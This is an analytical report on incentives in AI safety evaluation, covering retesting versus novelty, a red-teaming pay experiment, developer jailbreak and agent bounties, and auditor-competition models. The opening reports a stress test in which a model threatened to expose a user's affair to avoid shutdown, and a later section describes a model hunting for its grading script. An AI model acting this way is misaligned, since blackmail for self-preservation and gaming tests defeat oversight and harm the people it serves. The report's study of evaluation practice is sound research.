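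In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models read a fictional user's emails and learned that he planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team kept closing off harmless options until the harmful one looked best. He thought a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" was valuable because it would teach people about the risk. The result made headlines and came up in Congress, mostly without that context. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, says the team stated prominently that it was a stress test and not normal use. The episode shows how much attention a contrived scenario can attract, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a retest to produce it.

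### Journals and conferences

Academic evaluators need publications, and journals in other fields rarely publish replications, which repeat earlier studies. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a study of the 100 journals with the highest five-year impact factors, which measure how often researchers cite a journal's papers. Only 1% of the studies in those journals were replications. In a survey of people who review papers for social science journals, 54% preferred studies with new findings.

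Researchers seem to face only a modest penalty when a striking result turns out to be wrong. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that papers that failed to replicate drew more citations than those that held up, even after the failure became public. Only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers and estimated that a published failure to replicate was associated with an average 14% fall in citations over 14 years. Both findings can be true, since a paper can lose some citations and still be cited more than less exciting work.

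Much AI safety research bypasses journals. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, lists 36% as available only in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. One of them, AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations. Posting online removes a check on exaggerated claims, but it also lets evaluators publish retests that an editor might reject as unoriginal. The difficulty is getting people to read them.

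Academic rewards are starting to change. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, invited papers that reproduce, audit or stress-test earlier evaluations. It also made reproducibility an official track and promised, in its *MLRC 2026* announcement, to value failed reproductions as highly as confirmations. These changes should help researchers who check whether published results are right, but they may do less for an evaluator that runs a sound, familiar test on a new model and finds nothing unusual.

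### Grants and recruitment

Leicht thinks different kinds of evaluation depend on different sources of money. Commercial demand supports assurance services, which check a narrow band of capabilities and risks close to companies' immediate interests. Funders concerned with AI safety support evaluators that study risks further in the future, which the assurance market can't cover. On this account, donors are sensible to ignore routine checks because customers will pay for them.

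But some known risks may attract funding from neither companies nor donors. A company that licenses an image generator has a reason to check that it works and complies with the law. It has less reason to pay for tests of how other companies' users might misuse the same model, such as by making sexual images of people without their consent. A donor worried about future catastrophes may regard that harm as already well understood. Leicht doesn't make this argument, but it follows from his account if commercial demand is as narrow as he suggests.

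Alarming results can also change where grants go. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, describes evaluations as a way to direct scarce money and researchers to the most serious threats. A test that exaggerates one threat therefore takes resources from others. The usual defence of "scary demos" is that they bring new money into the field. Mayne expects this gain to outweigh the distortion, but he thinks the defence leaves out other harms. Exaggeration can damage the field's credibility, and poor tests make progress harder to measure. New money also tends to stay with the threat that attracted it, so demonstrations of scheming are unlikely to bring in money for research on AI's effects on society.

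Evidence on whether research funders favor novelty is mixed. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which randomly assigned reviewers gave highly novel proposals lower scores. They also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to choose those that people rated as novel. Funders may like a result that is new but fits a worry they already have.

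A routine check can even cost a field its grants. In the 1970s several researchers claimed apes had learned to use language. Herb Terrace was enthusiastic at first, but he recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, and found the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. After he published, funders withdrew from ape-language research. Summerfield and colleagues tell this story as a warning about bias, but it also suggests why researchers whose grants depend on a phenomenon might put off checking it.

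Recruitment could also push evaluators towards new findings. Evaluators compete for a small number of skilled people, and academics know that hiring panels often judge them on a few of their best publications. A job that involves original research may therefore appeal to them more than one that involves repeating last year's tests. There seems to be no study of whether this affects which tests evaluators run.

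### Results that make a model look powerful

Developers can benefit from frightening results about their models. Leicht gives the example of OpenAI, whose claim to be approaching artificial general intelligence looks stronger when outsiders report that its models can plan and scheme. A warning that a model could help hackers is also evidence that it is good at programming.

Leicht worries that striking findings will damage evaluators' credibility over time. If their results look like part of a developer's publicity, people will suspect collaboration. The same result can also convince someone worried about AI that a model can deceive, while a sceptic sees a model that did what the prompt set it up to do. When developers keep releasing models after alarming results, with no visible harm, policymakers learn to ignore the next warning.

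Leicht also points to conflicts of interest outside the developers. Some funders support both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluator. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it reduced political support for the bill. Leicht thinks evaluators should provide technical services and let others decide when developers must buy them. He also wants tests to lead to clear recommendations, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits.

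Leicht offers reasoning and examples rather than measurements, and he wrote when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model and no jurisdiction required a model to pass specific tests before release. His complaint is more about drama than novelty, and retests can be dramatic, such as METR's repeated task-length measurements on new models. Retests that show a model becoming more powerful therefore suit both the press and the developer. If Leicht is right, the retests most likely to be neglected are those that show no change, or a harm that involves no impressive skill.

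Developers sometimes ask explicitly for novel findings. In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding "novel" vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomes the openness but notes that the contest did not emphasise familiar harms, such as child sexual abuse material or unhealthy attachment to chatbots. She also says it is unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. The next section covers experiments on how paying for novelty affects what red teamers find.

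### Why effort follows the reward

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest. In their opening example, teachers who are paid according to pupils' scores on a test of basic skills have a reason to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the test doesn't measure.

In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks and keeps adding effort to each until the last unit costs as much as it earns. When two tasks compete for the same hours, a higher reward for one makes time spent on the other more expensive. Suppose the school can measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly and cannot measure the teaching of higher-order thinking at all. The best bonus for each unit of basic-skills teaching is then:

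*b = B₁ − B₂ × d*

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of basic-skills teaching, B₂ is the value of one more unit of higher-order teaching, and d is the amount of higher-order teaching the teacher gives up to provide the extra unit of basic skills. If B₁ is 5, B₂ is 6 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 2, less than the 5 that the extra basic-skills teaching is worth. If d is 1, the formula gives −1, so the school should pay no bonus.

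Holmstrom and Milgrom go further and prove that a fixed fee can be the best contract for a building contractor. In their example, the homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and careless work makes the whole job worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all effort into speed. The result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide it between speed and care as the homeowner asks.

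Public attention works like a bonus for new findings, although no one sets it deliberately. An evaluator's staff may care enough about safety to do some retests anyway, just as the contractor does some careful work for a fixed fee. But the more attention new findings bring, the more reputation the evaluator gives up for each day it spends retesting.

The comparison is imperfect, because retests are easy to count but it's harder for outsiders to judge how thorough they were. Rewarding the number of risks retested could therefore produce many shallow tests, the same problem as in teaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest reducing the reward for the competing task, or giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. An evaluator could, for example, have a retesting team whose pay and promotion don't depend on publicity.

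Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, built a related model of scientists' careers. A scientist divides limited resources between seeking new findings and confirming earlier ones, and chooses how large to make each study of something new. Each additional publication adds less career value than the last, but new findings bring a bonus. Using values from the scientific literature, they found that an ambitious scientist should put most effort into new findings and run studies so small that they have only a 10–40% chance of detecting a real effect. About half the resulting papers would reach wrong conclusions. In the model, slightly reducing the novelty bonus while giving more credit for additional publications moves effort back towards confirmation.

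### An invented example with 100 staff-days

Suppose an evaluator has 100 staff-days to spend on a new model. Retesting each of ten known risks takes 8 days. A new study takes 40 days and earns an expected 8 units of reputation. The best plan depends on how much reputation each retest earns.

| Plan | Days used | Reputation if a retest earns 1 | If it earns 2 | If it earns 3 | Known risks untested |
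|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies, two retests | 96 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 8 |
| One study, seven retests | 96 | 15 | 22 | 29 | 3 |
| Ten retests | 80 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

If a retest earns 1 unit, the evaluator earns the most by doing two studies and two retests, which leaves eight known risks untested. If a retest earns between 1.6 and about 2.67 units, the evaluator earns the most by doing one study and seven retests. Above 2.67 units, it earns the most by retesting all ten risks, even though the remaining 20 days are too few for a new study.

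A retest that earns 2 units earns more per day than a study (0.25 units versus 0.2). The evaluator still leaves three risks untested, because retesting them would earn 6 units but mean giving up a study worth 8. This obstacle would disappear if evaluators could do smaller studies.

Extra staff don't necessarily lead to more retests. With 120 days and retests worth 1 unit each, the best plan is three new studies and no retests. If retests are worth more than 1.6 units each, the best plan is one study and all ten retests. This assumes that a third study would earn as much as the first, which may be too generous, since journalists and funders can tire of similar findings. The numbers are made up, so the example shows how the trade-off works but not how large it is.

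### The case for looking for new failures

Evaluators that only retested known risks would never discover the failures nobody has thought of. Mayne argues that the first job of safety evaluations is to list the threats, and that one demonstration that a failure can happen is enough to put it on the list. Summerfield and colleagues criticise the methods of scheming research because they take the risk seriously, and they don't argue that researchers should stop. Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, agrees that the field needs better experiments, but he told Transformer that it will also keep needing fast, less rigorous exploration because AI capabilities change so quickly.

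Old tests also become less informative. Axios reported in July 2026 that many leading models were outgrowing existing benchmarks. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a model that regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it and often claimed to remember tasks it had seen before. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that evaluations can stay informative only if testers allow for models that understand their situation and reason strategically. If such a model passes a familiar test, the result may tell the evaluator very little.

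Tests wear out, which is a strong reason to write new tests but a weaker reason to look for new risks. An evaluator can write new scenarios for an old risk, and if the model passes, the evaluator has improved coverage without finding anything new. This work may take longer than a retest and get no more attention, so worn-out tests could make the incentive problem worse.

New findings improve later coverage only if someone keeps testing for them. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the gpt-oss contest that "every new issue found can become a reusable test". That is true, but someone has to pay for the reuse. In the invented example, if each of the two studies adds one failure to the list, the evaluator faces twelve known risks next year. If the rewards haven't changed, it again retests only two.

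### What it costs to miss a known failure

An evaluator could lose reputation if a model caused harm through a well-known failure that the evaluator hadn't checked. The example has so far left out this reason to retest. Suppose the evaluator would lose 20 units of reputation for such a miss, and a retest that gains it 1 unit also removes the risk of blame. If each skipped risk has a 3% chance of leading to blame, avoiding that blame is worth 0.6 units. This raises the value of a retest to 1.6 units, the point at which the evaluator drops one of its studies. If the chance of blame were a little over 8%, it would retest everything.

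The deterrent therefore depends on who gets the blame. An evaluator that agreed to test only biological risks can fairly say that self-harm was outside its scope. The public will probably blame the developer first, and if no evaluator tested the risk, no single evaluator stands out as the one at fault. There seems to be no documented case of an AI evaluator losing work or reputation because it failed to retest a known risk.

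Evaluators do face criticism for exaggeration. After *Lessons from a Chimp* appeared, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that the evaluations it criticised were "effectively designed to grab headlines". He went further than Summerfield and colleagues, who noted that their objections didn't apply to every study. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose work they had praised for its strong control condition, complained about being grouped with the rest. His complaint suggests that, more generally, the evaluator behind a dramatic result gets most of the attention, but careful evaluators also lose credibility if people stop believing such results.

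### How evaluators divide their time

No published study appears to measure how AI evaluators divide their effort between new research and retests. Evaluators do some retesting, since SecureBio and METR have both run established tests on successive models. The study of system cards described in the previous section counts evaluations, but it doesn't show what the evaluators chose not to do.

The closest evidence is about the upkeep of public benchmarks. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* classifies the code repositories of 137 of its 195 benchmarks as stale. A stale repository may still work, but it often needs changes to support new models and software. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found widespread, persistent defects in the code and documentation of safety benchmarks. Researchers were no more likely to adopt benchmarks with better code, so benchmark authors gain little from maintaining theirs.

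The reputation argument would lead us to expect neglect of upkeep, but benchmarks may also be neglected because academics change jobs, grants end, or the benchmarks deserve to be abandoned. The number of new benchmarks published rose by 307% in 2023, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. The catalogue describes this as a possible shift from producing benchmarks to refining them. If that is right, the rewards for novelty may have limits, at least for benchmarks.

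## Paying testers for new failures: experiments and bug bounties

Rewarding novelty can also improve coverage. When many red teamers attack a model separately, they tend to try the same obvious things, so they find the same failures repeatedly and miss others. Paying extra for failures nobody else has found should lead them to try different things. The economists Dominik Rehse, Sebastian Valet and Johannes Walter tested this in two experiments whose hypotheses and analyses they preregistered. The finished account is a chapter of Walter's dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026). The introduction to an unfinished draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), gives the number of participants as "over 200", but the actual total was 1,075.

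### How the experiments worked

The researchers recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All were based in the United States and had agreed to see potentially harmful content. After a five-question check that they understood the instructions, each participant held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model with fairly loose safeguards. They had to make the model produce harassing text, using any topic or tactic they liked. The median completion time was about 35 minutes.

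Software scored each of the model's replies immediately. OpenAI's moderation tool rated how harassing a reply was, from 0 to 1. To measure novelty, the software converted the reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated its distance from the most similar earlier reply. A novelty score near 0 meant that someone in the same experimental group had already elicited almost the same text. The comparison excluded replies from the participant's current chat, so people could refine an attack without lowering their novelty score.

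The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two pay rules. The harm-only group saw the harm score and earned a bonus for the most harassing reply in each chat. The novelty group saw both scores and earned a bonus based on harm multiplied by novelty (novelty-weighted harm).

In April, the researchers scored novelty from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could never earn more than the harm-only group for the same harm. People who expect less money may try less hard, which could distort the comparison. In July, the researchers therefore scored novelty from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much for the same harm.

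Suppose the full bonus for a chat is £1, and a participant gets the model to write an insult that scores 0.6 for harm and 0.4 for novelty. The harm-only rule pays 60p. The April novelty rule pays £1 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 24p. If the July scale adds 1 to novelty, the July rule pays £1 × 0.6 × 1.4, or 84p. The table compares this hypothetical insult with a milder but more unusual chant.

| Invented reply | Harm | Novelty | Harm-only rule | April novelty rule | July novelty rule |
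|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar insult | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60p | 24p | 84p |
| Unusual chant | 0.3 | 0.9 | 30p | 27p | 57p |

Under the April rule, the chant pays slightly more than the insult, even though the chant is half as harmful. Under the July rule, the insult pays more again, because a completely unoriginal reply still earns its full harm bonus. The July change protected the novelty group's pay, but it also made pay depend less on novelty.

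### Less harm and no more novelty

The novelty group achieved about a fifth less novelty-weighted harm than the harm-only group in both experiments, although the researchers had expected it to achieve more. They scored each participant by averaging the highest-scoring reply from each of their chats. In April the novelty group averaged 0.072 and the harm-only group 0.092. In July the averages were 0.079 and 0.097.

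The evidence for this drop is only suggestive. One-sided tests of whether the harm-only group did better gave p-values of 0.025 and 0.037. But the researchers had predicted the opposite, so two-sided tests, which allow for a difference in either direction, are fairer. Those gave borderline p-values of 0.050 and 0.074, although Walter describes both results as statistically significant. Getting the same result twice makes chance a less likely explanation.

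The fall in harm is clearer. In April, the average harm score was 0.222 in the harm-only group and 0.160 in the novelty group (two-sided p = 0.005). In July, the scores were 0.241 and 0.187 (two-sided p = 0.016). Average novelty was almost identical in the two groups. The messages that people in the novelty group wrote to the model were more spread out in meaning, but only by about 0.3% in April and 0.2% in July, and the model's replies were no more novel overall.

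Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the result. The novelty group sent fewer messages per chat than the harm-only group in April (8.5 against 9.3), but in July, when it was better paid, it sent about as many (9.5 against 9.7) and still drew out less harm. The researchers think that pursuing two goals at once divided people's attention, and they found that most tactics drew out less harm when the novelty group used them, which supports this explanation. The novelty score also gave little guidance, because participants could learn from a low score that others had found something similar, but not where to look next.

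Skill mattered more than the pay rule. Participants with above-median earnings produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harm, and even they did no better when paid for novelty. Both groups also relied on obvious approaches that worked less well than indirect ones. The researchers conclude that choosing skilled testers and training them should come before fine-tuning their pay.

### Rewarding novelty only above a minimum level of harm

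Original but harmless replies are no use to a red-teaming organiser, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only replies that reached a minimum harm score of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. This made eight comparisons across the two experiments. The novelty group's replies were significantly more novel in seven of them and had significantly more novelty-weighted harm in four. In April, for example, among replies that scored at least 0.25 for harm, novelty-weighted harm averaged 0.269 in the novelty group and 0.241 in the harm-only group.

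These results suggest that a better rule would pay for novelty only when a finding is harmful enough to matter. With a minimum harm score of 0.5 added to the April rule, the invented chant would earn nothing and the insult would still earn 24p. To earn more, a tester would need to find something as harmful as the insult but less familiar. For example, a reply that scored 0.6 for harm and 0.9 for novelty would earn 54p.

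But the researchers never paid anyone under such a rule. They applied the minimums to replies already produced under the other rules, and the analysis was not among their preregistered hypotheses. The novelty group produced more weak replies, and leaving these out hides that drawback of paying for novelty. A tester who knew about the minimum might avoid those failures, or might give up on unfamiliar approaches that rarely reach it. The researchers also suggest separating the goals in time, so that testers first explore widely and then try to draw out harm in the most promising areas.

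### Online recruits and professional evaluators

In the experiments, online recruits spent about half an hour looking for one kind of harm in one small model, and software judged the results. Professional evaluators have more skill and usually more time, and the researchers acknowledge that professionals might respond differently to a novelty bonus. The better participants showed no gain, which hints that skill alone doesn't solve the problem, but a good Prolific recruit may still be much less skilled than a professional.

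The experiments also used a narrower sense of novelty than the one that matters for an evaluator's reputation. A harassing slogan could count as novel because earlier participants had obtained only harassing jokes, whereas an evaluator gets attention for finding a kind of failure that nobody has reported before.

The testers also had no list of known failures to check and no new version of the model on which to retest old findings, so the results can't show that evaluators neglect known risks. But they suggest that a bonus for novelty can make testers worse at finding a harm they have been told to look for.

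### What developers' bounties pay for

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report faults in its products. Software companies have long used bounties to find security flaws, and AI developers have begun to use them for harmful model behaviour. OpenAI ran an early example in 2022, the ChatGPT Feedback Contest, and based a third of the score on novelty and new understanding of the system. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) reports that OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought that no entry had taught OpenAI anything valuable, although the contest produced more examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design.

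Under its rules in July 2024, OpenAI's security bounty still offered no money for reports of model-behaviour problems, apart from possible rewards for some academic research. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) opened a bounty for "universal jailbreaks", single prompts that make a model answer a whole set of forbidden questions about biology or chemistry. It has since run similar bounties on newer models.

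OpenAI (2026) launched a broader Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It covers AI agents that outsiders can trick into harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways to bypass its account controls. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in private programmes for particular harms, and does not pay for prompts that merely make a model rude. SecurityWeek reported that the top reward is $7,500.

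*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes similar choices by other developers. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreak techniques that make its models answer a set of harmful biology questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for faults such as AI systems taking harmful actions or leaking users' data, but nothing for jailbreaks that produce forbidden content or for false statements by a model. The bounties' listed rewards cover biological misuse and the security of AI agents but not biased answers or harmful advice to distressed users, although OpenAI considers other direct routes to user harm case by case if researchers can propose a specific fix.

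Ordinary security flaws can earn much more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its security rewards in November and now offers a base payment of up to $100,000 for exceptional findings. The company gives larger bonuses to regular contributors and sets aside extra money for tests of newly launched features. Walter cites field evidence that higher bounties draw people towards more valuable targets. Extra money for new features could therefore draw testers away from older ones, although nobody may have had time to find the faults in a new product.

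### Minimum standards in bounty rules

Bounty rules already set minimum standards of the kind the experiments support. OpenAI's biological bounties award the full prize only for a prompt that gets answers to every question. In the Safety Bug Bounty, an attack that hijacks an agent through hidden instructions must work at least half the time. The new security rules also add 15% for reproducible proof, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Companies need some way to discourage weak reports. Clubic notes that curl, an open-source software project, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some written with AI.

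A high standard can also exclude serious risks. The forum post calls the 50% requirement far too strict, because a rare failure can do great damage, and someone seeking help with a weapon may need only one successful attempt. For common harms such as minor data leaks, a failure that occurs half the time is worse than one that occurs once in a hundred attempts. For catastrophic harms, a lower threshold makes more sense, though OpenAI would then have to check more reports of flukes.

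### Whether repeat findings earn anything

A tester who finds a known failure usually earns little. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to answer all ten questions with one prompt and $10,000 to the first team to answer them with several prompts. Others could receive only smaller awards, at the company's discretion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* kept the $25,000 prize for the first success but cut the questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme continuous, but did not say in its announcement whether a second success would earn the same (OpenAI, 2026).

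Paying only the first finder of a fault saves money on repeat reports, which may add little. But Rethink Priorities argues that a developer can learn which attacks ordinary people find most easily by counting how often each kind is reported. Testers who expect no reward for a familiar attack have less reason to report it, so the developer may underestimate how common it is.

The biological bounties do encourage some retesting, because OpenAI has offered a new prize as it releases new models. Someone who defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards could try the same approach on GPT-5.6 and be paid if it still worked. After July 27, 2026, only GPT-5.6 remained in scope, so the programme no longer gave testers a reason to check GPT-5.5.

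None of these bounties pays for showing that a model resists an attack. Testers therefore have no financial reason to work through a list of known risks and record the ones that cause no trouble, although coverage depends on that work. The forum post reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had paid only six rewards, and that the average over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely reason is that the systems are mostly robust, but adds that too few people may be looking or that OpenAI may be rejecting too many submissions. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects.

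### Who may enter and what they may publish

The Safety Bug Bounty is public, but OpenAI admits people to its biological bounties only by application or invitation, and looks for experience in red teaming, security or biology. Anthropic also selects participants with relevant experience for its jailbreak bounty, according to the forum post. Vetting limits how many people practise getting dangerous information out of a model, but it also excludes people who might think of something the experts have missed. The post suggests letting newcomers qualify by showing their skill in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive.

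Participants in OpenAI's biological bounties must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The 2025 terms covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so a tester could not publish even a general account of a weakness without permission. Keeping a working jailbreak secret is sensible, since anyone who read it could use it. But Rethink Priorities warns that a bounty can also pay people to keep quiet about failures they would otherwise have made public. It recommends that organisers announce their disclosure policy in advance, and in most of the designs it favours, they also publish the submissions they judge safe to release.

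A developer could also publish how many people took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded, without revealing any prompts. Those figures would help outsiders tell a model that withstood serious testing from one that few people had tried to break.

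## What happens when evaluators compete

Evaluation organisations compete for clients, grants, staff and attention, and demand for embedded evaluators will probably bring more of them into the field. Competition could lead developers to choose lenient evaluators. It could also lead evaluators to improve their methods and cover different risks, or to crowd onto the same few popular tests because the results are widely recognised.

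There is hardly any direct evidence from AI evaluators about the effects of competition. The available material consists of arguments, a large study of vehicle inspections, data on public AI benchmarks and three formal models.

### The debate over the number of evaluators

People working on AI safety have debated online whether more evaluation teams would start a race to the bottom. If a government required a certificate before a developer could train or release a powerful model, developers would have a reason to choose the approved evaluator that was easiest to satisfy, and strict evaluators would lose market share.

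One participant described a version of this in which nobody acts in bad faith. Several groups propose safety standards, and developers choose a consultancy's standard because it has experience in other industries, although the standard largely ignores catastrophic risks. Developers are then in no hurry to adopt stricter evaluations because they have just introduced one set. The participant guessed there was about a 10% chance that a less demanding group would outcompete stricter evaluators, and noted that other people seemed confident this wouldn't happen. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture resembles the start of this scenario, but Anthropic has also given METR employee-level access, and there is no evidence that Accenture's standards are weaker.

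If developers wanted evaluators to find faults, for example because a failure after release would hurt their share price, evaluators could compete to find the most faults. But the easiest faults to find may not be the most dangerous, so evaluators could still leave rare and catastrophic failures untested.

Defenders of competition doubt that anyone could limit the field to one evaluator, and they wouldn't want that. Rival teams can develop different schools of thought, which reduces the risk that everyone shares a blind spot. But rivalry may discourage evaluators from sharing techniques. An evaluator that publishes a good technique gives away an advantage and may help developers train their models to pass its tests. If it keeps the technique to itself, other evaluators' tests are weaker than they could be.

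The debate produced two ideas for rewarding accuracy. One is to send evaluators a stream of models, some with deliberate flaws, and see who finds the flaws. This would be expensive, and a model with a dangerous flaw would itself be a hazard. The other is for the evaluator to collect a fee and owe the developer a much larger sum if it misses a problem. That sum would have to stay well below the developer's losses, or the developer might profit from a failure. The penalty also wouldn't deter evaluators from missing a catastrophe that left nobody to collect it.

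The best-known third-party evaluators already specialise, which fits the hopeful prediction, but this may reflect their founders' interests more than competition. An evaluator with more requests than it can handle also has little need to win clients by being lenient.

### What competition did to vehicle inspections

The best field evidence on leniency comes from vehicle emissions tests in the United States, where private firms do the testing in most states that require it. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution that a lenient test allows harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Firms with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The paper also cites economic theory suggesting that a single tester may be less corrupt than two rivals.

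Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk that AI auditors, too, will end up "rubber stamping" the companies they judge because they compete for those companies' contracts. Like the driver, an AI developer chooses its tester, and other people may suffer if the test is lax.

Drivers still have more to gain from a lenient test than AI developers do, because they need a pass to keep their cars on the road and have many similar garages to choose from, whereas developers can usually release a model without one. Bennett et al. expect the problem to be worse when firms can't compete on price, and AI evaluators can set their own fees. But price competition could also reduce coverage, since an evaluator can lower its price by running fewer tests.

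### Why paying only for catches can fail

A government might try to counter leniency by paying evaluators for every unsafe company they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to show how this could backfire.

Their model has 50 AI companies and 50 evaluators, which they call auditors. Each auditor chooses to do high-quality or low-quality work. High-quality work costs the auditor 1 unit more than clients pay for it, while low-quality work breaks even. In the main results, a high-quality auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company and a low-quality auditor has no chance. The government can't tell the two types of auditor apart in advance.

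The companies race to develop a valuable new technology. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one. Each company sees how good its auditor is before it acts and follows one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is good. Over time, companies and auditors tend to copy their more successful peers.

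Bova et al. compare two ways for the government to pay auditors. Under "Adversarial Incentives", it pays them a bounty for catching unsafe companies. Under "Vigilant Incentives", it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table applies their formulas to a payment of 1.2 units.

| What companies do | Bounty: high-quality auditor | Bounty: low-quality auditor | Vigilant: high-quality auditor | Vigilant: low-quality auditor |
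|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row explains the main result. A high-quality auditor deters these companies from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty, and loses 1 unit however large the bounty is. Auditors therefore shift towards low-quality work, and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant scheme, the same high-quality auditor keeps its payment and ends up 0.2 units ahead, while a low-quality auditor must return its payment.

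To make high-quality work worthwhile against these companies, the payment *g* has to satisfy:

*g > (profit of low-quality work − profit of high-quality work) / (1 − p²)*

*p* is the chance that a low-quality auditor catches an unsafe company. If *p* is 0, the payment only has to exceed the profit gap of 1 unit. If *p* is 0.5, the payment has to exceed 1.33 units, because a low-quality auditor will sometimes get lucky and keep the money.

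The vigilant scheme has weaknesses too. If companies are always safe, a low-quality auditor earns a full unit more than a high-quality one, as the top row of the table shows. Auditors can become complacent, and unsafe behaviour returns. The scheme also needs a government that can discover what auditors missed, for example by monitoring AI incidents. If the risk of disaster is low, good auditors may slow down work that society would want done faster.

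Mixing bounties into the vigilant scheme weakened it only slightly when they made up a tenth of the payments, but the scheme collapsed when they made up a fifth. This matters even for evaluators that never receive a government payment, because reputation can act as a bounty. Bova et al. warn against rating systems that give the most trust to auditors who catch unsafe behaviour, especially if that trust brings in future work. The attention that striking findings attract could have the same effect. Bova et al. add that auditors paid for catches might exaggerate faults when companies are behaving well.

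They don't apply this criticism to ordinary bug bounties. A company that runs one generally isn't punished for what testers find, so it has no reason to behave well only when good testers are watching. It would have a reason to if a regulator penalised companies directly for bounty results.

The model is less informative about how many evaluators there should be. Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference, but the number affects only how auditors learn from one another, and they don't compete on price or leniency. Bova et al. expect that if they did, having few auditors would mean an even smaller proportion of high-quality ones. In the emissions study, by contrast, firms became more lenient as they faced more rivals.

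When Bova et al. reduced the number of AI companies to 10, the benefits of paying auditors weakened. This is a concern because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. Bova et al. also replaced the auditors with a single government regulator that was equally good at detection. The regulator deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies much more often when the risks were low.

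### Why evaluators might crowd onto the same tests

Researchers want to compare their results with other people's, so they are drawn to tests that many others have already used. But a heavily used test can lose value as developers tune their models to it. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) combines these effects in a model of how evaluators choose benchmarks.

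At each step, one evaluator arrives. With probability γ (gamma) it publishes a new test. Otherwise it picks an existing one, and the chance that it picks test *i* is proportional to the test's pull:

*pull of test i = Aᵢ^α × exp(−β × Oᵢ)*

*A* is the test's authority, which stands for citations, use and other signs of popularity, and *O* is its overuse. The exponent α sets how strongly authority attracts users, and β sets how strongly overuse puts them off. Choosing a test adds 1 to both its authority and its overuse, and the overuse of every other test falls slightly.

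Suppose there are only two tests, with authorities of 9 and 1. The table shows the chance of choosing each.

| Settings | Popular test | Obscure test |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1, no overuse | 90% | 10% |
| α = 1, β = 0.5, overuse of 4 and 0 | 55% | 45% |
| α = 1.5, no overuse | 96% | 4% |
| α = 1.5, β = 0.05, overuse of 4 and 0 | 96% | 4% |

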